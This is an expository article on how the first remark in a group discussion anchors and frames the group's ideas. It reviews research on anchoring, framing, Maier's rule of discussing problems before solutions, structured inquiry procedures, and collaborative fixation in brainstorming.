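# How the first contribution frames a group's ideas and hypotheses

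## First contributions, anchors and frames

The first contribution to a group's discussion is the first idea, explanation, number or problem description that the other members hear or read. It may be the opening remark in a meeting, the email that called the meeting, or a figure at the top of a form. Researchers have studied its effects in brainstorming, medical diagnosis, intelligence analysis and peer review, largely because they suspect that whoever goes first influences the group more than they should.

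Suppose an online shop redesigns its website and sales fall the following week. Three colleagues meet to find out why. The first says, "The new checkout page confuses people." The second agrees and says the payment button is too low on the screen. The third thinks the main problem is that the page makes customers open an account. The meeting feels productive because they now have three hypotheses and mildly disagree about which to test, but all three are versions of one hypothesis, that the checkout page is badly designed. Nobody has suggested that a fault in the payment system may be rejecting good cards, or that a competitor started a sale on the day of the redesign. Either idea might have come up at once if someone else had spoken first.

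Anchoring occurs when an early value or idea influences later judgments more than its worth as evidence justifies. Framing is describing a problem in a way that brings some explanations or options to mind and leaves others out. If the first speaker guesses that one customer in five gives up at the checkout, and her colleagues' estimates then cluster around 20 percent however weak her grounds are, that is anchoring. Turning "why did sales fall?" into "what is wrong with the checkout page?" is framing, and it can affect the group's thinking before anyone makes an estimate. A single sentence can both anchor and frame, so the two are easy to confuse.

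### Anchoring: the wheel of fortune

The standard demonstration comes from the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). They spun a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects to get a number between 0 and 100. They then asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and what the percentage was. The median estimate was 25 among subjects who got a 10 and 45 among those who got a 65. Paying subjects for accuracy did not reduce the gap.

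Anchoring on numbers in general has held up very well. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis in *Management Science*, covers 2,601 effects and finds an average of 0.825 standard deviations. That is large by the field's conventions, and remains so after correction for journals' preference for positive results. Klein, Ratliff and colleagues, in *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (2014), repeated a set of well-known psychology experiments with 6,344 participants in 36 samples. Anchoring appeared in every sample on all four estimation questions. The effects ranged from 1.17 standard deviations, for the distance between San Francisco and New York, to 2.42, for the number of babies born each day in the United States.

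Neither result fully confirms the wheel experiment, though. Klein and colleagues took their questions from a separate 1995 study and used no random numbers. As *is anchoring a reliable cognitive bias*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out, they told participants, truthfully, that the answer lay above or below some figure. A true bound is information that a sensible person would use. The meta-analysis reports reduced or null effects for random numbers and for numbers that just happen to be in view.

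The sharpest disagreement is over prices. In 2003 Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec asked 55 business students whether they would pay a sum equal to the last two digits of their social security number for a bottle of wine, a keyboard and other goods, then asked the most they would pay. The digits strongly predicted these maximum prices. *is anchoring a reliable cognitive bias* reviews attempts to repeat this. A Swedish team got similar results in 2010. Two later teams, in 2012 and 2020, rolled dice in front of the participants instead and found no effect, but they also asked for selling prices, so the dice were not the only change.

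There is only poor evidence that people half-believe an official-looking number means something and lose that belief when the number comes from dice. In Chapman and Johnson's 1999 study, about a third of participants said that the social security digits were informative, yet the digits predicted those participants' answers less well than everyone else's. In *Anchoring on valuations and perceived informativeness*, Ioannidis (2023) told some participants more than others about how he had arrived at the anchor. He expected the fuller explanation to weaken the anchor's effect, but the explanation strengthened it.

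A number that might be informative reliably moves people's estimates, while a plainly random one does so only sometimes, and nobody has established why. Potentially informative numbers matter more for groups, because a colleague's opening remark is hardly ever plainly random, but bias is also harder to prove when the number might be informative.

The mechanism is unsettled too. Tversky and Kahneman thought that people start from the anchor, adjust away from it and stop too soon. If so, hurrying them should leave them closer to the anchor. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, tested this in four studies with 898 people. In one, 180 participants estimated the lengths of rivers after a hint that the true figure was below a number twice too high or above one about half the real length. The high hints produced estimates about 1,570 kilometres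 longer on average, for rivers of about the same average length. A two-minute limit made no significant difference, and it made none in the other three studies. (The people under the limit did finish sooner, but they did not report feeling more hurried, which weakens that particular test.)

*A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, an experiment with 1,968 participants, points the other way. Giving people a second mental task increased anchoring, and the results as a whole fit adjustment accounts better than some rival accounts. There is currently little evidence that a few more minutes' thought will wear away the effect of a first remark.

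### Framing: the disease problem

Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, define a "decision frame" as a person's conception of the acts, outcomes and contingencies that belong to a choice. In their best-known problem, an outbreak is expected to kill 600 people. One group of 152 people chose between a programme that would save 200 people and a programme with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody, and 72 percent took the certain option. Another group of 155 chose between the same two programmes, described in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die, and under the second there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. Only 22 percent of this group took the certain option.

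This result has replicated more cleanly than the wheel experiment, though the effect was about half as large as in the original. Klein and colleagues found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations, compared with 1.13 originally, and it was statistically significant in 31 of their 36 samples.

People may be reacting to a gap in the description, since "200 people will be saved" does not mention the other 400, while the gamble states both of its outcomes. DeKay and Dou (2024), in *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions in Gains and Losses*, attribute part of the effect to this mismatch. But in a 2026 follow-up with 1,697 participants, 477 of whom chose between fully described options, DeKay found that framing effects persisted.

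The disease problem shows that wording can reverse a preference between two visible options. In the sales meeting, people overlooked an option, and a less famous problem in the same article comes closer to that. Tversky and Kahneman gave 150 people two decisions side by side. The first was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25 percent chance of winning $1,000, and the second was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75 percent chance of losing $1,000. Most people, 73 percent, took the sure gain and the risky loss, and only 3 percent took the opposite pair. Yet the opposite pair is better, because it offers the same chances with $10 more to win and $10 less to lose. When the researchers added up the pairs and showed the totals to 86 other people, every one of them chose the better pair. That pair had been available to the first group too, but the layout presented two separate questions, and people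 answered them separately.

### Four routes

The remark about the checkout page could have shaped the meeting in four ways. The simplest is by conveying information. If the speaker spent the morning reading customers' complaints, her colleagues should take the checkout page more seriously than before.

It also brings related ideas to mind. Tversky and Kahneman write that most people wrongly judge r to be more common as the first letter of an English word than as the third, because it is much easier to search memory by first letters. "Checkout page" is a similar search cue. It easily brings to mind buttons, forms and forgotten passwords, but not a competitor's sale. In the same article, Tversky and Kahneman warn that people may badly underestimate a risk if some of the dangers "simply do not come to mind".

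The first contribution also makes it harder to disagree. A colleague who suspects the payment system now has to offer her idea as a correction, possibly to her boss, because someone else spoke first.

Talk also uses up attention and time. While three people discuss where a button should go, none of them is reading the payment logs, and a half-hour meeting can end before anyone changes the subject. Turn-taking makes this worse because groups lose ideas when only one person can speak at a time, an effect called production blocking.

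Each route can narrow what people say without changing what they privately believe. This is obvious when a colleague keeps quiet or runs out of time. Someone who never thought of the competitor's sale might still call it likely if asked about it in a questionnaire. Information can have the same effect. A listener may take a well-informed remark as a sign of what the meeting is about, and hold back her payment theory without thinking it any less probable. Rafiee Rad, Braun and Roy warn in *Anchoring as a Structural Bias of Deliberation* that an advantage for early speakers can worsen two familiar failures of group discussion, spurious unanimity and members' silence about what only they know. To tell whether members changed their beliefs or only what they said, a researcher needs their private judgments as well as a record of the meeting.

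### Bias or learning

Following a well-informed colleague is learning. Suppose the second person came into the sales meeting giving the checkout page a 30 percent chance of being the cause. She reckons that the first speaker would blame the page 60 percent of the time if it were at fault, and 20 percent of the time if it were not. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives

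(0.30 × 0.60) / (0.30 × 0.60 + 0.70 × 0.20) = 0.18 / 0.32 ≈ 0.56

A move from 30 to 56 percent is exactly what the remark deserves. If she moves to 80, the excess is anchoring.

In a real meeting nobody knows these figures, so the size of the move proves little. *is anchoring a reliable cognitive bias* makes the same point about the laboratory studies. It argues that people reasonably assume an experimenter will not mention a wildly misleading number, and that following anchors would improve their estimates if the anchors were nearer the truth. The post adds that anchoring is strongest where people know least, as Bayes' rule predicts, and *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* likewise found less of it among people who felt they knew more. But this pattern does not show that people are treating the anchor as evidence. Someone who merely adjusts from it until a number sounds plausible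 would show the same pattern, because she would stop sooner the less she knew.

A better test is to change the order of the contributions and nothing else. An order effect is a change in the group's result caused only by the order in which people contributed. Tversky and Kahneman found a similar effect in individuals. They gave high school students five seconds to estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and gave other students the same product written from 1 up to 8. The median estimate was 2,250 for the descending sequence and 512 for the ascending one, while the correct answer is 40,320. Both groups saw the same numbers, so the difference cannot come from one group learning something the other did not.

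In a test based on the sales meeting, the three colleagues would each write down a view beforehand and then draw lots for who speaks first. If many such meetings tend to settle on whichever cause was raised first, the speaking order is responsible. Drawing lots is necessary because people who choose when to speak may go first when they know most, which would give the group a good reason to favor the first view.

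Rafiee Rad and colleagues define anchoring in groups as an effect of speaking order. In their computer model, it arises even among agents that revise their opinions by a rational rule. An order effect therefore shows that the group's result depends on something that should not matter, but not that any member reasoned badly. The same is true of information cascades, in which people sensibly copy earlier choices.

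Alternatively, a researcher can make the first contribution uninformative and tell everybody so, as with the wheel and the dice. Any movement towards it is then unjustified. But most meetings are not like this, and people who ignore a pair of dice may still give too much weight to a colleague's half-informed guess.

### Interactive and nominal groups

Much of the research on idea generation starts from a simpler comparison, between interactive and nominal groups. In an interactive group, people generate ideas or judge together and encounter each other's contributions as they go. A nominal group is the same number of people working alone, whose results the researcher pools afterwards. For the sales problem, the researcher would compare three colleagues around a table with three colleagues who each write a list in a separate room, removing duplicates when combining the lists. The groups must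 be the same size because three people will usually think of more ideas than one, so showing that a meeting outperforms a lone worker proves very little.

If people working in separate rooms think of the payment fault and the competitor's sale, and people meeting around a table do not, then meeting has made the group miss those explanations. The opening remark may not be the cause, since taking turns to speak could have had the same effect whatever anyone said. To show that the opening remark is responsible, a researcher has to start some groups with "the new checkout page confuses people" and others with "the payment system is rejecting cards", keep everything else the same, and count the explanations each group fails to mention.

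## Discussing the problem before proposing solutions: Maier's groups

In *Assets and Liabilities in Group Problem Solving* (1967), the psychologist Norman Maier argued that people working on a hard problem get into ruts, but that the members of a group are usually in different ones. One medical researcher may keep trying to make people immune to a germ, while another keeps trying to destroy whatever carries it. If they meet, each may knock the other out of a rut. But this only works if both approaches come up, and Maier thought that groups often prevent that by turning to solutions too soon. He proposed requiring groups to discuss the problem as thoroughly as they can before anyone suggests a solution.

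### Three workers who rotate jobs

The psychologist Robyn Dawes described the rule, and a role-play that Maier devised to demonstrate it, in *Rational Choice in an Uncertain World* (1988). The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky quoted the passage in his LessWrong post *Hold Off On Proposing Solutions* (2007), and more than a hundred later posts and comments on the site link to that post.

In the role-play, three assembly-line workers rotate among three jobs of unequal difficulty. The most able worker is also the most dominant, and he insists on rotating because he hates being bored. The least able worker knows that he does the harder jobs worse than the other two, and he agreed to rotate only because the most able worker dominates him. An efficiency expert then recommends that they stop rotating, because productivity could rise by 20 percent if the most able worker always did the hardest job and the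 least able always did the easiest. Participants play the three workers and a foreman, and discuss the recommendation.

Groups without Maier's rule immediately argued about whether productivity mattered more than the workers' autonomy and freedom from boredom. Groups with the rule were much more likely to find a compromise, in which the two abler workers swap jobs and the least able stays on the easiest one. The compromise raises productivity by 19 percent, compared with 20 percent under the expert's plan. It also gives the ablest worker some variety, and the least able no longer has to do jobs that he does badly.

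This solution is hard to see while everyone is arguing about whether to rotate, because that question treats the three workers alike. It is much easier to see once the group learns that one of them never wanted to rotate. He has little reason to say so in an argument over the expert's plan, where he would be siding against his dominant colleague. He has more reason to say so if the foreman asks what each man thinks of the work. This explanation of why the rule helped is only a guess, since Dawes reports which solution the groups reached but not how they reached it.

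The role-play suggests that a group can move away from an existing proposal if its members stop adding proposals of their own and discuss the work for a while. It does not isolate the effect of the first contribution, because every group started with the same proposal from the expert.

### What the 19 percent measures

The 19 percent productivity gain from the compromise and the 20 percent gain from the expert's plan are both part of the exercise. Nobody in the experiment assembled anything, so the 19 percent doesn't measure the effect of Maier's rule. The groups differed in how often they arrived at the compromise. Dawes gives no figure for this difference, only "a much higher probability".

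The 19 percent figure is also hard to trace further back than Dawes. MarkusQ, a reader of Yudkowsky's post, looked for the original and found that Maier often used a problem called "Changing Work Procedures", but found no publication by Maier that matched Dawes's description. Other readers suggested checking Maier's 1963 book on problem-solving discussions and a 1959 article by Hoffman and Maier about a problem of fairness. Without the original counts, there is no way to tell how large the rule's effect was.

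Maier's own review supports the rule more generally, citing several of his studies for the claim that solutions improve, and members accept them more readily, when the discussion leader delays the turn to solutions. Maier and his colleague L. Richard Hoffman also had untrained leaders get a solution from their groups and then ask for another. The second solution tended to be better than the one the groups had first been content with. Maier's explanation was that the dominant person had won his point the first time and so stopped dominating. Spending longer on the problem, or being unable to repeat the first solution, may also have helped.

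The evidence is weaker for broader versions of the advice. Dawes used the rule with groups he led, particularly on very tough problems, because he thought people were quickest to propose solutions to those. He had the impression that it helped, but admitted he had no objective way to judge. Yudkowsky agrees emphatically about tough problems, complaining of people who decide within seconds how to build a beneficial artificial intelligence, and extends the advice to a person thinking alone.

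In support he cites a finding about 24 people who predicted their own future choices. On average they gave a 66 percent probability to the option they thought more likely, so about eight of them should have chosen the other one, but only one did. They had evidently made up their minds earlier than they realized. It does not follow that they would have chosen better by waiting, and none of them was choosing as part of a group.

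### The valence index

Maier and Hoffman also looked for the point at which a group stops collecting ideas and starts settling on one. They studied leaderless groups of three or four people and sorted the comments about each proposed solution. A solution's valence index is the number of favourable comments so far minus the number of unfavourable ones. Comments that only describe or explore the solution don't count.

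About 85 percent of the time, groups adopted the first solution to reach a score of 15, whatever its quality, and all their members were satisfied with it. They were unlikely to seriously consider better solutions that came up afterwards.

Suppose that the three colleagues at the online shop are now discussing what to do about their falling sales. Someone proposes a new design for the checkout page at the start of the meeting. After a quarter of an hour, someone else proposes checking whether the payment system is rejecting good cards, which happens to be the real cause. An invented tally might look like this:

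| Minutes | New checkout design: comments for and against | Index so far | Payment check: comments for and against | Index so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 7 for, 1 against | 6 | not yet proposed | – |
| 5–10 | 6 for, 2 against | 10 | not yet proposed | – |
| 10–15 | 6 for, 1 against | 15 | not yet proposed | – |
| 15–20 | 3 for, 0 against | 18 | 6 for, 1 against | 5 |

About six in seven of the colleagues' comments on each idea are favourable, but they have had 20 minutes to praise the new design and only five to praise the payment check. If Maier and Hoffman are right, the group had more or less made its choice after 15 minutes, before anyone had mentioned the payment system.

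The index counts comments rather than supporters, so one enthusiast can add ten points to an idea by praising it ten times. Maier worried that skilled manipulators could use this to get more influence than their numbers deserved. He also reports that the threshold of 15 hardly depends on the kind of problem or the exact size of the group, which is a little surprising, since one would expect a larger group to produce more comments of every kind.

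An early proposal has longer to collect praise, but under the model it does not necessarily win. If the new design had received four compliments and six objections, it would have stood at minus two, and the payment check could easily have overtaken it.

It is less clear that reaching 15 causes a group to adopt a solution, because people praise what they already prefer. If all three colleagues came to the meeting convinced that the checkout page was to blame, they would praise the new design and then adopt it, and the index would predict their decision without having influenced it. To test whether praise has an effect, an experimenter would have to plant extra compliments for a randomly chosen solution and see whether groups adopted it more often.

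In 1982 McPhee, Poole and Seibold proposed a rival to the index that looks at how favourable and unfavourable comments are distributed among the members. In their model, 15 favourable comments from one person may not count the same as five from each of three people, even though the totals are equal. In *Individual and Group in Group Problem Solving* (1994), Hoffman and Kleinman compared several versions of this model with the original index in 42 decision-making groups. The rival had some success in predicting decisions, but the simple group total generally did better. This lends some support to Maier and Hoffman's idea that a solution builds up momentum in the group as a whole. However, Hoffman helped invent the index, so the same result from someone else would be more persuasive, and better prediction does not show that the comments caused the decision.

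### What a delay leaves open

Maier's rule keeps early solutions out of the discussion, but somebody still has to state the problem. The rule allows "We need to find out what's wrong with the checkout page" because it doesn't propose a solution. That sentence could still narrow the next half hour of discussion almost as much as "let's redesign the checkout page" would. The person most likely to say it is whoever is running the meeting, who also enforces the rule. Maier saw part of this danger. He wanted leaders to manage the procedure and leave the ideas to others, and he cites an experiment in which merely appointing someone as leader made that person dominate the discussion.

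People's descriptions of a problem also depend on their jobs. *Microfoundations of Strategic Problem Formulation* (Baer, Dirks and Nickerson, 2012) cites a 1958 study in which executives from different departments looked at the same data and named the most important problem. Eighty-three percent of the sales executives named sales, compared with 29 percent of the others. *Problem Defining and the Consulting Process* warns that consultants, too, may see whichever problem their own specialty treats, and calls solving the wrong problem a "Type III error." If a sales executive opens the meeting, the group may spend the half hour before proposing solutions on a sales problem.

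A different complaint is that the rule forbids a perfectly good way of thinking. Several of Yudkowsky's readers made versions of it. One said that people with some technical training who suggest an approach are only naming what they would try first, and that evidence soon corrects them once someone starts spending money on it. Another worried about "analysis paralysis". (A third replied, sensibly, that how long to think and how to divide up the time are separate questions, and that Maier's rule is about dividing it up.)

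The most telling example comes from a programmer who signs as Zian. On one project he repeatedly asked his users what they needed, wrote little stories to check that he had understood them, and made paper prototypes and pretend emails. Then his manager sat down to try the system, opened a pretend email and started to save the attached files. Despite all his careful discussion of the problem, Zian hadn't seen that nobody needed the new software. He and his manager both realized this almost as soon as the manager tried the mock solution, and they cancelled the project.

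Another reader, who designs systems for clients, uses an absurd solution on purpose. When some clients would not describe their problem, he handed them his pen and asked whether the pen solved it. They said no, and he asked how they knew. One of them eventually named something the pen did not do, so he wrote that down as a requirement and gave them the pen again.

Some academic writing on design is also hard to reconcile with strictly separating problems from solutions. Stempfle and Badke-Schaub, who study how design teams think, write that designing requires people to make a space of goals and a space of solutions overlap. That seems difficult if a team has to finish exploring one before looking at the other. The article *Identifying Viable “Need–Solution Pairs”* is subtitled "Problem Solving Without Problem Formulation".

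These are good reasons to let people try out solutions, but they weaken Maier's argument less than they seem to, because he was worried about solutions that people defend. Nobody was attached to the pen, and Zian's manager could drop the software because they had built it out of paper. Maier's review describes how members come to care more about winning the argument than about finding the best answer. An easy test is one of the few things that can end such an argument quickly, so a group that can run one probably should. When a group can't test a proposal easily, as with a company reorganization or a new curriculum, people are likely to start defending an early solution long before there is evidence about whether it works.

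A compromise is to write down solutions as they occur to people, use them to examine the problem further, and judge them later. One reader had just learned this in a course on TRIZ, a method for solving technical problems. It lets the group keep whatever a solution reveals about the problem. It should also stop the tally, since people won't praise a solution they aren't discussing.

However, the more time a group spends discussing the problem, the less it has to consider what might go wrong with its solution. *Microfoundations of Problem Solving* describes experiments in which directing people's attention to framing made them think more about restructuring the problem, while directing it to implementation made them think more about a solution's contingencies and consequences.

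### Writing down symptoms, then causes

Baer and colleagues try to address both the opening description and the early solution. They point out that every solution implies some formulation of the problem, so whoever proposes a solution early can limit the group to formulations that suit their own interests. An earlier draft of their article, *A Theory of Strategic Problem Formulation* (2008), gives the example of a business school whose graduates were slipping in the placement rankings. Interviewers had complained that the students lacked communication and analytic skills, and the dean asked a committee to address this. The members from accounting and finance quickly proposed more courses in accounting and finance, and other members responded with their own solutions.

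For people who like to think in solutions, the example suggests that some proposals teach a group less than others. A failed prototype teaches everybody something, but when a professor requests more courses in his own subject, his colleagues mostly respond with similar requests. Baer and colleagues intend their procedure for complex problems with unclear causes, and for teams whose members have different knowledge and goals.

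They call the procedure collaborative structured inquiry. It begins with a framing phase, in which a facilitator asks everyone to avoid causes and solutions. Each member, working alone, writes down all the symptoms that seem to accompany the one that prompted the inquiry, along with evidence that they exist. This step adapts the nominal group technique, in which people list their ideas privately before discussing them. The members then take turns revealing one symptom at a time until they have heard them all. They discuss each one, decide by consensus whether it belongs on the list, and produce a document whose wording they all accept.

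In the formulation phase, the group goes through the same steps for causes, still without discussing solutions. Any cause that could explain at least one of the symptoms counts as an alternative formulation of the problem, and the group finishes with a set of these formulations. It then sends both documents to stakeholders outside the group and asks them to add any missing symptoms or causes, with evidence.

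At the online shop, the inquiry began with a fall in sales. Three colleagues first list what they have noticed, each working alone. One writes that more customers are leaving at the last step of the purchase. Another writes that sales have also fallen in the phone app, which still has the old checkout page. The third has seen complaints about declined cards. When they compare lists, the new page already looks like a weak explanation, and nobody has had to contradict a colleague.

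This procedure is independent-first, meaning that members record their own ideas or judgments before they encounter those of others. Someone still has to share the first symptom, but by then the others have written theirs down. Baer and colleagues also expect symptoms to cause less political trouble than solutions, because it is harder to tell from a symptom who will gain or lose.

An early contribution can still narrow the search. Someone has to announce the symptom that starts the inquiry, and everyone then looks for others that go with it. Baer and colleagues' definition of a relevant cause makes this worse, because it excludes any cause that would also produce symptoms outside the agreed list, even if that cause explains some of the symptoms on it. If a payment fault would also lead customers to ring their banks, and nobody at the shop has listed such calls, the fault is strictly irrelevant,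 although it explains the fall in sales. An outsider might supply the missing symptom, but in the published procedure outsiders see the list only after the group has finished with causes. In the 2008 draft they reviewed it before the group moved on to causes, which seems the better order.

Requiring unanimity is also risky. Baer and colleagues hope that members will share more of what they know if they cannot outvote each other. But the rule also gives a veto to each member, who can use it to keep an embarrassing symptom off the list. The draft cites research in which organizations often avoided formulations that would have reflected badly on their managers' past decisions.

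The evidence for the procedure is thin. The draft cites experiments from the 1960s, including the one on second solutions, to support separating the problem from its solutions. For the procedure as a whole, it describes three applications. At a consumer products company, senior management quickly adopted many of the recommendations. At the business school, where earlier attempts had ended in acrimony, the entire faculty backed a redesigned programme. At a large health-care system, participants and their managers thought the outcome exceeded their objectives. Baer and colleagues say that these cases are not an empirical test, and there were no comparable committees working without the procedure.

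Another weakness of the three cases is that they mostly report whether senior managers accepted the result. Baer and colleagues warn against judging a group this way, because members would then hold back controversial ideas. They judge a group by how many alternative and relevant formulations it finds. The published article leaves the cases out, mentions preliminary evidence of success without presenting it, and calls for empirical research. A later article, *Strategizing before strategic decision making* (Nickerson and Argyres, 2018), formulates the problem in a single case in several ways to show how much the choice of formulation can change a decision. This gives a reason to want a procedure that works, but does not test the one Baer and colleagues propose.

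A proper test would be hard to run. The draft argues that laboratory experiments with students are unlikely to be suitable, because the procedure is meant for people whose interests really conflict. Researchers would need to find real committees with something at stake and randomly assign some of them to use the procedure while the rest met as usual. They could then count the plausible causes each committee found and check later how often the real cause was among them.

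## Brainstormers who see other people's ideas: Kohn and Smith's experiments

People in different ruts may help each other out of them, as Maier hoped, but they can also lead each other into the same one. Kohn and Smith's *Collaborative fixation* (2010) reports three experiments in which students listed ways to improve their university. Those who saw other people's ideas came up with fewer kinds of idea themselves. Collaborative fixation is this narrowing toward the kinds of idea that others have shown them.

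The students were brainstorming, which means listing as many ideas as possible and leaving criticism for later. Maier's groups had to settle on one solution, so they could argue down a good idea or hear it too late. Brainstormers don't have to choose, so if four of them list ideas for twenty minutes and none mentions the library, either nobody thought of it or somebody did and kept quiet. Much of the later research has been about distinguishing these two explanations.

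### Four students and a chat window

In the experiment that Fradera (2011) describes in *Stuck on your ideas*, each student spent twenty minutes at a computer listing ways to improve Texas A&M University. Half worked in groups and could read three other members' ideas in a chat window. The others worked alone, and Kohn and Smith pooled their lists afterwards to make nominal groups. The researchers then sorted the ideas into categories, such as transportation and food, and counted the ideas and the categories.

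The nominal groups had more ideas and covered more categories. RapidBI's *Group think limits brainstorming benefits*, a consultancy's blog post, reports that there were 160 participants and that the nominal groups had up to 44 percent more ideas.

Production blocking is an unlikely explanation because everyone can type in the chat window at once. But the students in groups also had messages to read, could leave the work to the other three, and may have felt shy about what they typed. The first experiment shows that exchanging ideas was associated with a narrower search, but there are several possible reasons for this.

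### Planted ideas

In the second experiment, each student had one partner, who was secretly working for the researchers. The partner sent between one and twenty ideas, all typical suggestions from the most common categories in the first experiment.

Students who received many of these ideas explored fewer categories, and their own ideas were less novel and resembled the ones they had seen. They rarely explored the uncommon categories that the partner had not used. The number of ideas did not change significantly, so they must have produced more ideas within each category they considered.

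That steady total helps to rule out some other explanations. If reading twenty messages had used up the students' time, or if a busy partner had encouraged them to coast, they should have written less. The steady total also means that fixation probably wasn't why the groups in the first experiment produced so many fewer ideas. Reading time or coasting could still explain that loss.

This experiment comes closer than most to testing the effect of a first contribution, because the researchers decided what the partner said. However, the narrowing appeared when the partner sent many ideas, and a single idea, comparable to an opening remark, was the fewest they tried. The planted ideas were also all ordinary. A group that starts with an unusual idea might fixate on that instead, which could be an improvement.

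### A five-minute break

In the third experiment, some students saw typical ideas only during the first half of the session. Those who then spent five minutes on an unrelated task produced 86 percent more ideas in the second half, in 57 percent more categories, than those who worked straight through.

Students who had seen no ideas in the first half gained nothing from the break. If the break had worked by resting people, it should have helped them too, so it apparently helped the others by letting their partners' ideas fade. Kohn's dissertation, *An examination of fixation in brainstorming*, is more cautious and calls the findings on breaks mixed.

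### Memory or manners

Kohn and Smith's explanation is about memory. If the colleagues at the online shop typed their ideas into a shared document, a first entry about the payment button would remind them of other faults in the page design. Each fault they added would bring page design to mind more easily and make it harder to think of the competitor's sale. Memory researchers know a similar effect from word lists. People trying to recall a list often remember fewer of the remaining words if someone reads them a few as a hint.

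Kohn says in Medical Xpress' *'That was my idea'* (2010) that this "can occur unconsciously". If he is right, good intentions shouldn't help much. Earlier work cited in *Thinking outside the box means thinking outside the search engine* counts against a rival explanation, that people treat the ideas they see as a hint about what the experimenter wants. Participants conformed to examples even when researchers explicitly told them not to. In a study of designers, those who saw an example product with serious flaws put the same flaws into their own designs, which they seem unlikely to have done to please the experimenter.

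People can also fixate without seeing anyone else's ideas. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that people whose ideas had succeeded went on to propose less varied ones, because they fixated on features of their earlier successes. Working alone therefore doesn't prevent fixation, but it makes four people less likely to fixate on the same thing, which is enough for a nominal group.

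Fear of judgment is a more serious rival explanation, since a shy brainstormer might stick to the kinds of idea that her colleagues have already shown to be acceptable. Zhou, Zhai and colleagues (2019), in *Exposure to Ideas, Evaluation Apprehension, and Incubation Intervals in Collaborative Idea Generation*, varied exposure and fear separately. They gave Chinese students 20 minutes to send in ideas for improving their universities, using the messaging service WeChat, and analysed the results of 80 pairs. In half the pairs, the partners could see each other's ideas. Separately, half the pairs expected other participants to evaluate their ideas, while the researchers promised the rest that nobody would judge the quality.

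| | Partners could not see each other's ideas | Partners could see them |
|---|---|---|
| No evaluation expected | 36.1 ideas per pair | 29.9 |
| Evaluation expected | 20.1 | 22.0 |

Pairs produced six fewer ideas when they saw each other's ideas and expected no evaluation, but seeing them made no significant difference when they expected one. If exposure did its harm through fear of judgment, it should have done the least harm to the people who expected no evaluation. Zhou and colleagues suggest that seeing a partner's ideas reminds people that they are not facing the judges alone.

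Seeing other people's ideas also narrowed the search, from an average of 14.1 categories to 12.6, and the researchers found no significant evidence that this effect depended on fear of evaluation. Expecting an evaluation narrowed the search more, from an average of 15.1 categories to 11.7. A manager who wants a wider range of ideas might do better to stop people worrying about evaluation than to stop them reading each other's lists.

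The separation isn't perfect, because a student who could see her partner's ideas also knew that her partner could see hers, and the promise that nobody would judge them may not have removed all the embarrassment.

Zhou and colleagues' other two experiments tested breaks. In one, 48 pairs saw each other's ideas. Those who stopped halfway for five minutes of logic puzzles produced 4.8 more ideas in the last ten minutes than those who worked straight through, and covered 2.75 more categories. But the groups did not differ significantly over the whole session.

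In the last experiment, 104 students worked individually. Three quarters of them received four common ideas, supposedly from a group member, during the first seven minutes. These ideas made no detectable difference in the first ten minutes. In the second ten, students who had received them and worked without a break produced about 1.8 fewer ideas than students who had received none, and covered 1.1 fewer categories. Both differences narrowly missed the threshold for statistical significance, which the researchers had made strict because they were making many comparisons.

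The delay makes sense if everyone begins with the obvious categories. Someone else's remark about cafeteria food would have little effect while people are still listing their own complaints about the food, but it would start to matter when they run out and need to think of something else. If so, a short meeting may show little sign of fixation because nobody has got past the obvious ideas yet.

A break seemed to solve the problem here too. Students who relaxed for five minutes produced 2.5 more ideas in the second half than those who had seen the same examples and kept going. But this experiment had no group that took a break without seeing examples, so it can't show that the break worked by undoing fixation. The relaxing students may also have kept thinking about the university, which would have given them five extra minutes. Kohn and Smith's third experiment is better evidence on this point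 because it included the missing comparison.

*Does collaboration improve or impede finding remote associations?* (Pavliuchik and Knoblich, 2026) complicates the memory explanation. Participants solved puzzles by finding one word that goes with three others, as "cheese" goes with "cottage", "Swiss" and "cake". Pairs who worked together solved fewer puzzles than people working in parallel, and took longer over the ones they solved. Their successive guesses were also closer in meaning, which is what fixation would produce. When the researchers let partners see each other's guesses without talking, the pairs still did worse, but the evidence of fixation disappeared.

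Kohn and Smith's students also never talked, but they did fixate. The tasks may explain the difference. A solver can drop a wrong guess at a word puzzle because it is plainly wrong, whereas a suggestion about parking can lead to more of them. Still, the silent pairs lost something by working together, and it doesn't seem to have been variety, which is a reason not to blame fixation for everything that goes wrong in a group. In *Does Collaboration Improve or Impair the Performance in a Divergent Problem-Solving Task?*, Maiborn, Pavliuchik and Knoblich have designed a follow-up with no single right answer, in which pairs think of unusual uses for ten everyday objects.

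### When other people's ideas help

Many researchers think that seeing other people's ideas helps brainstormers, usually because an idea can remind someone of a whole category she would otherwise have missed. The colleague who reads "payment button" may get stuck on page design, but if she had been stuck on prices, reading it would get her thinking about something else.

Nijstad and colleagues (2002), in *Cognitive stimulation and interference in groups*, found evidence for both effects. They showed people ideas from a wide range of categories or just a few. People who saw the wide range produced more diverse ideas than a control group, and those who saw many ideas from a few categories produced more ideas per category. Exposure generally helped because it let people switch between categories faster.

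This largely reconciles the two sides. Kohn and Smith's planted ideas all came from the most common categories, and their students explored those categories in more depth. A partner who sent twenty ideas from twenty unusual categories might have widened the search. On this view, the effect depends on how varied the early ideas are, and an opening remark is less likely to widen the search because a single idea usually belongs to a single category.

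The choice of measure also affects whether fixation is visible. *Cognitive and social comparison processes in brainstorming* describes an experiment with 160 participants in which seeing many ideas, and seeing common ones, led people to produce more ideas of their own. People can produce more ideas and still be fixated. A student who reads three complaints about parking and adds five more has been stimulated to write more, but only about parking. Detecting both effects requires counting categories as well as ideas.

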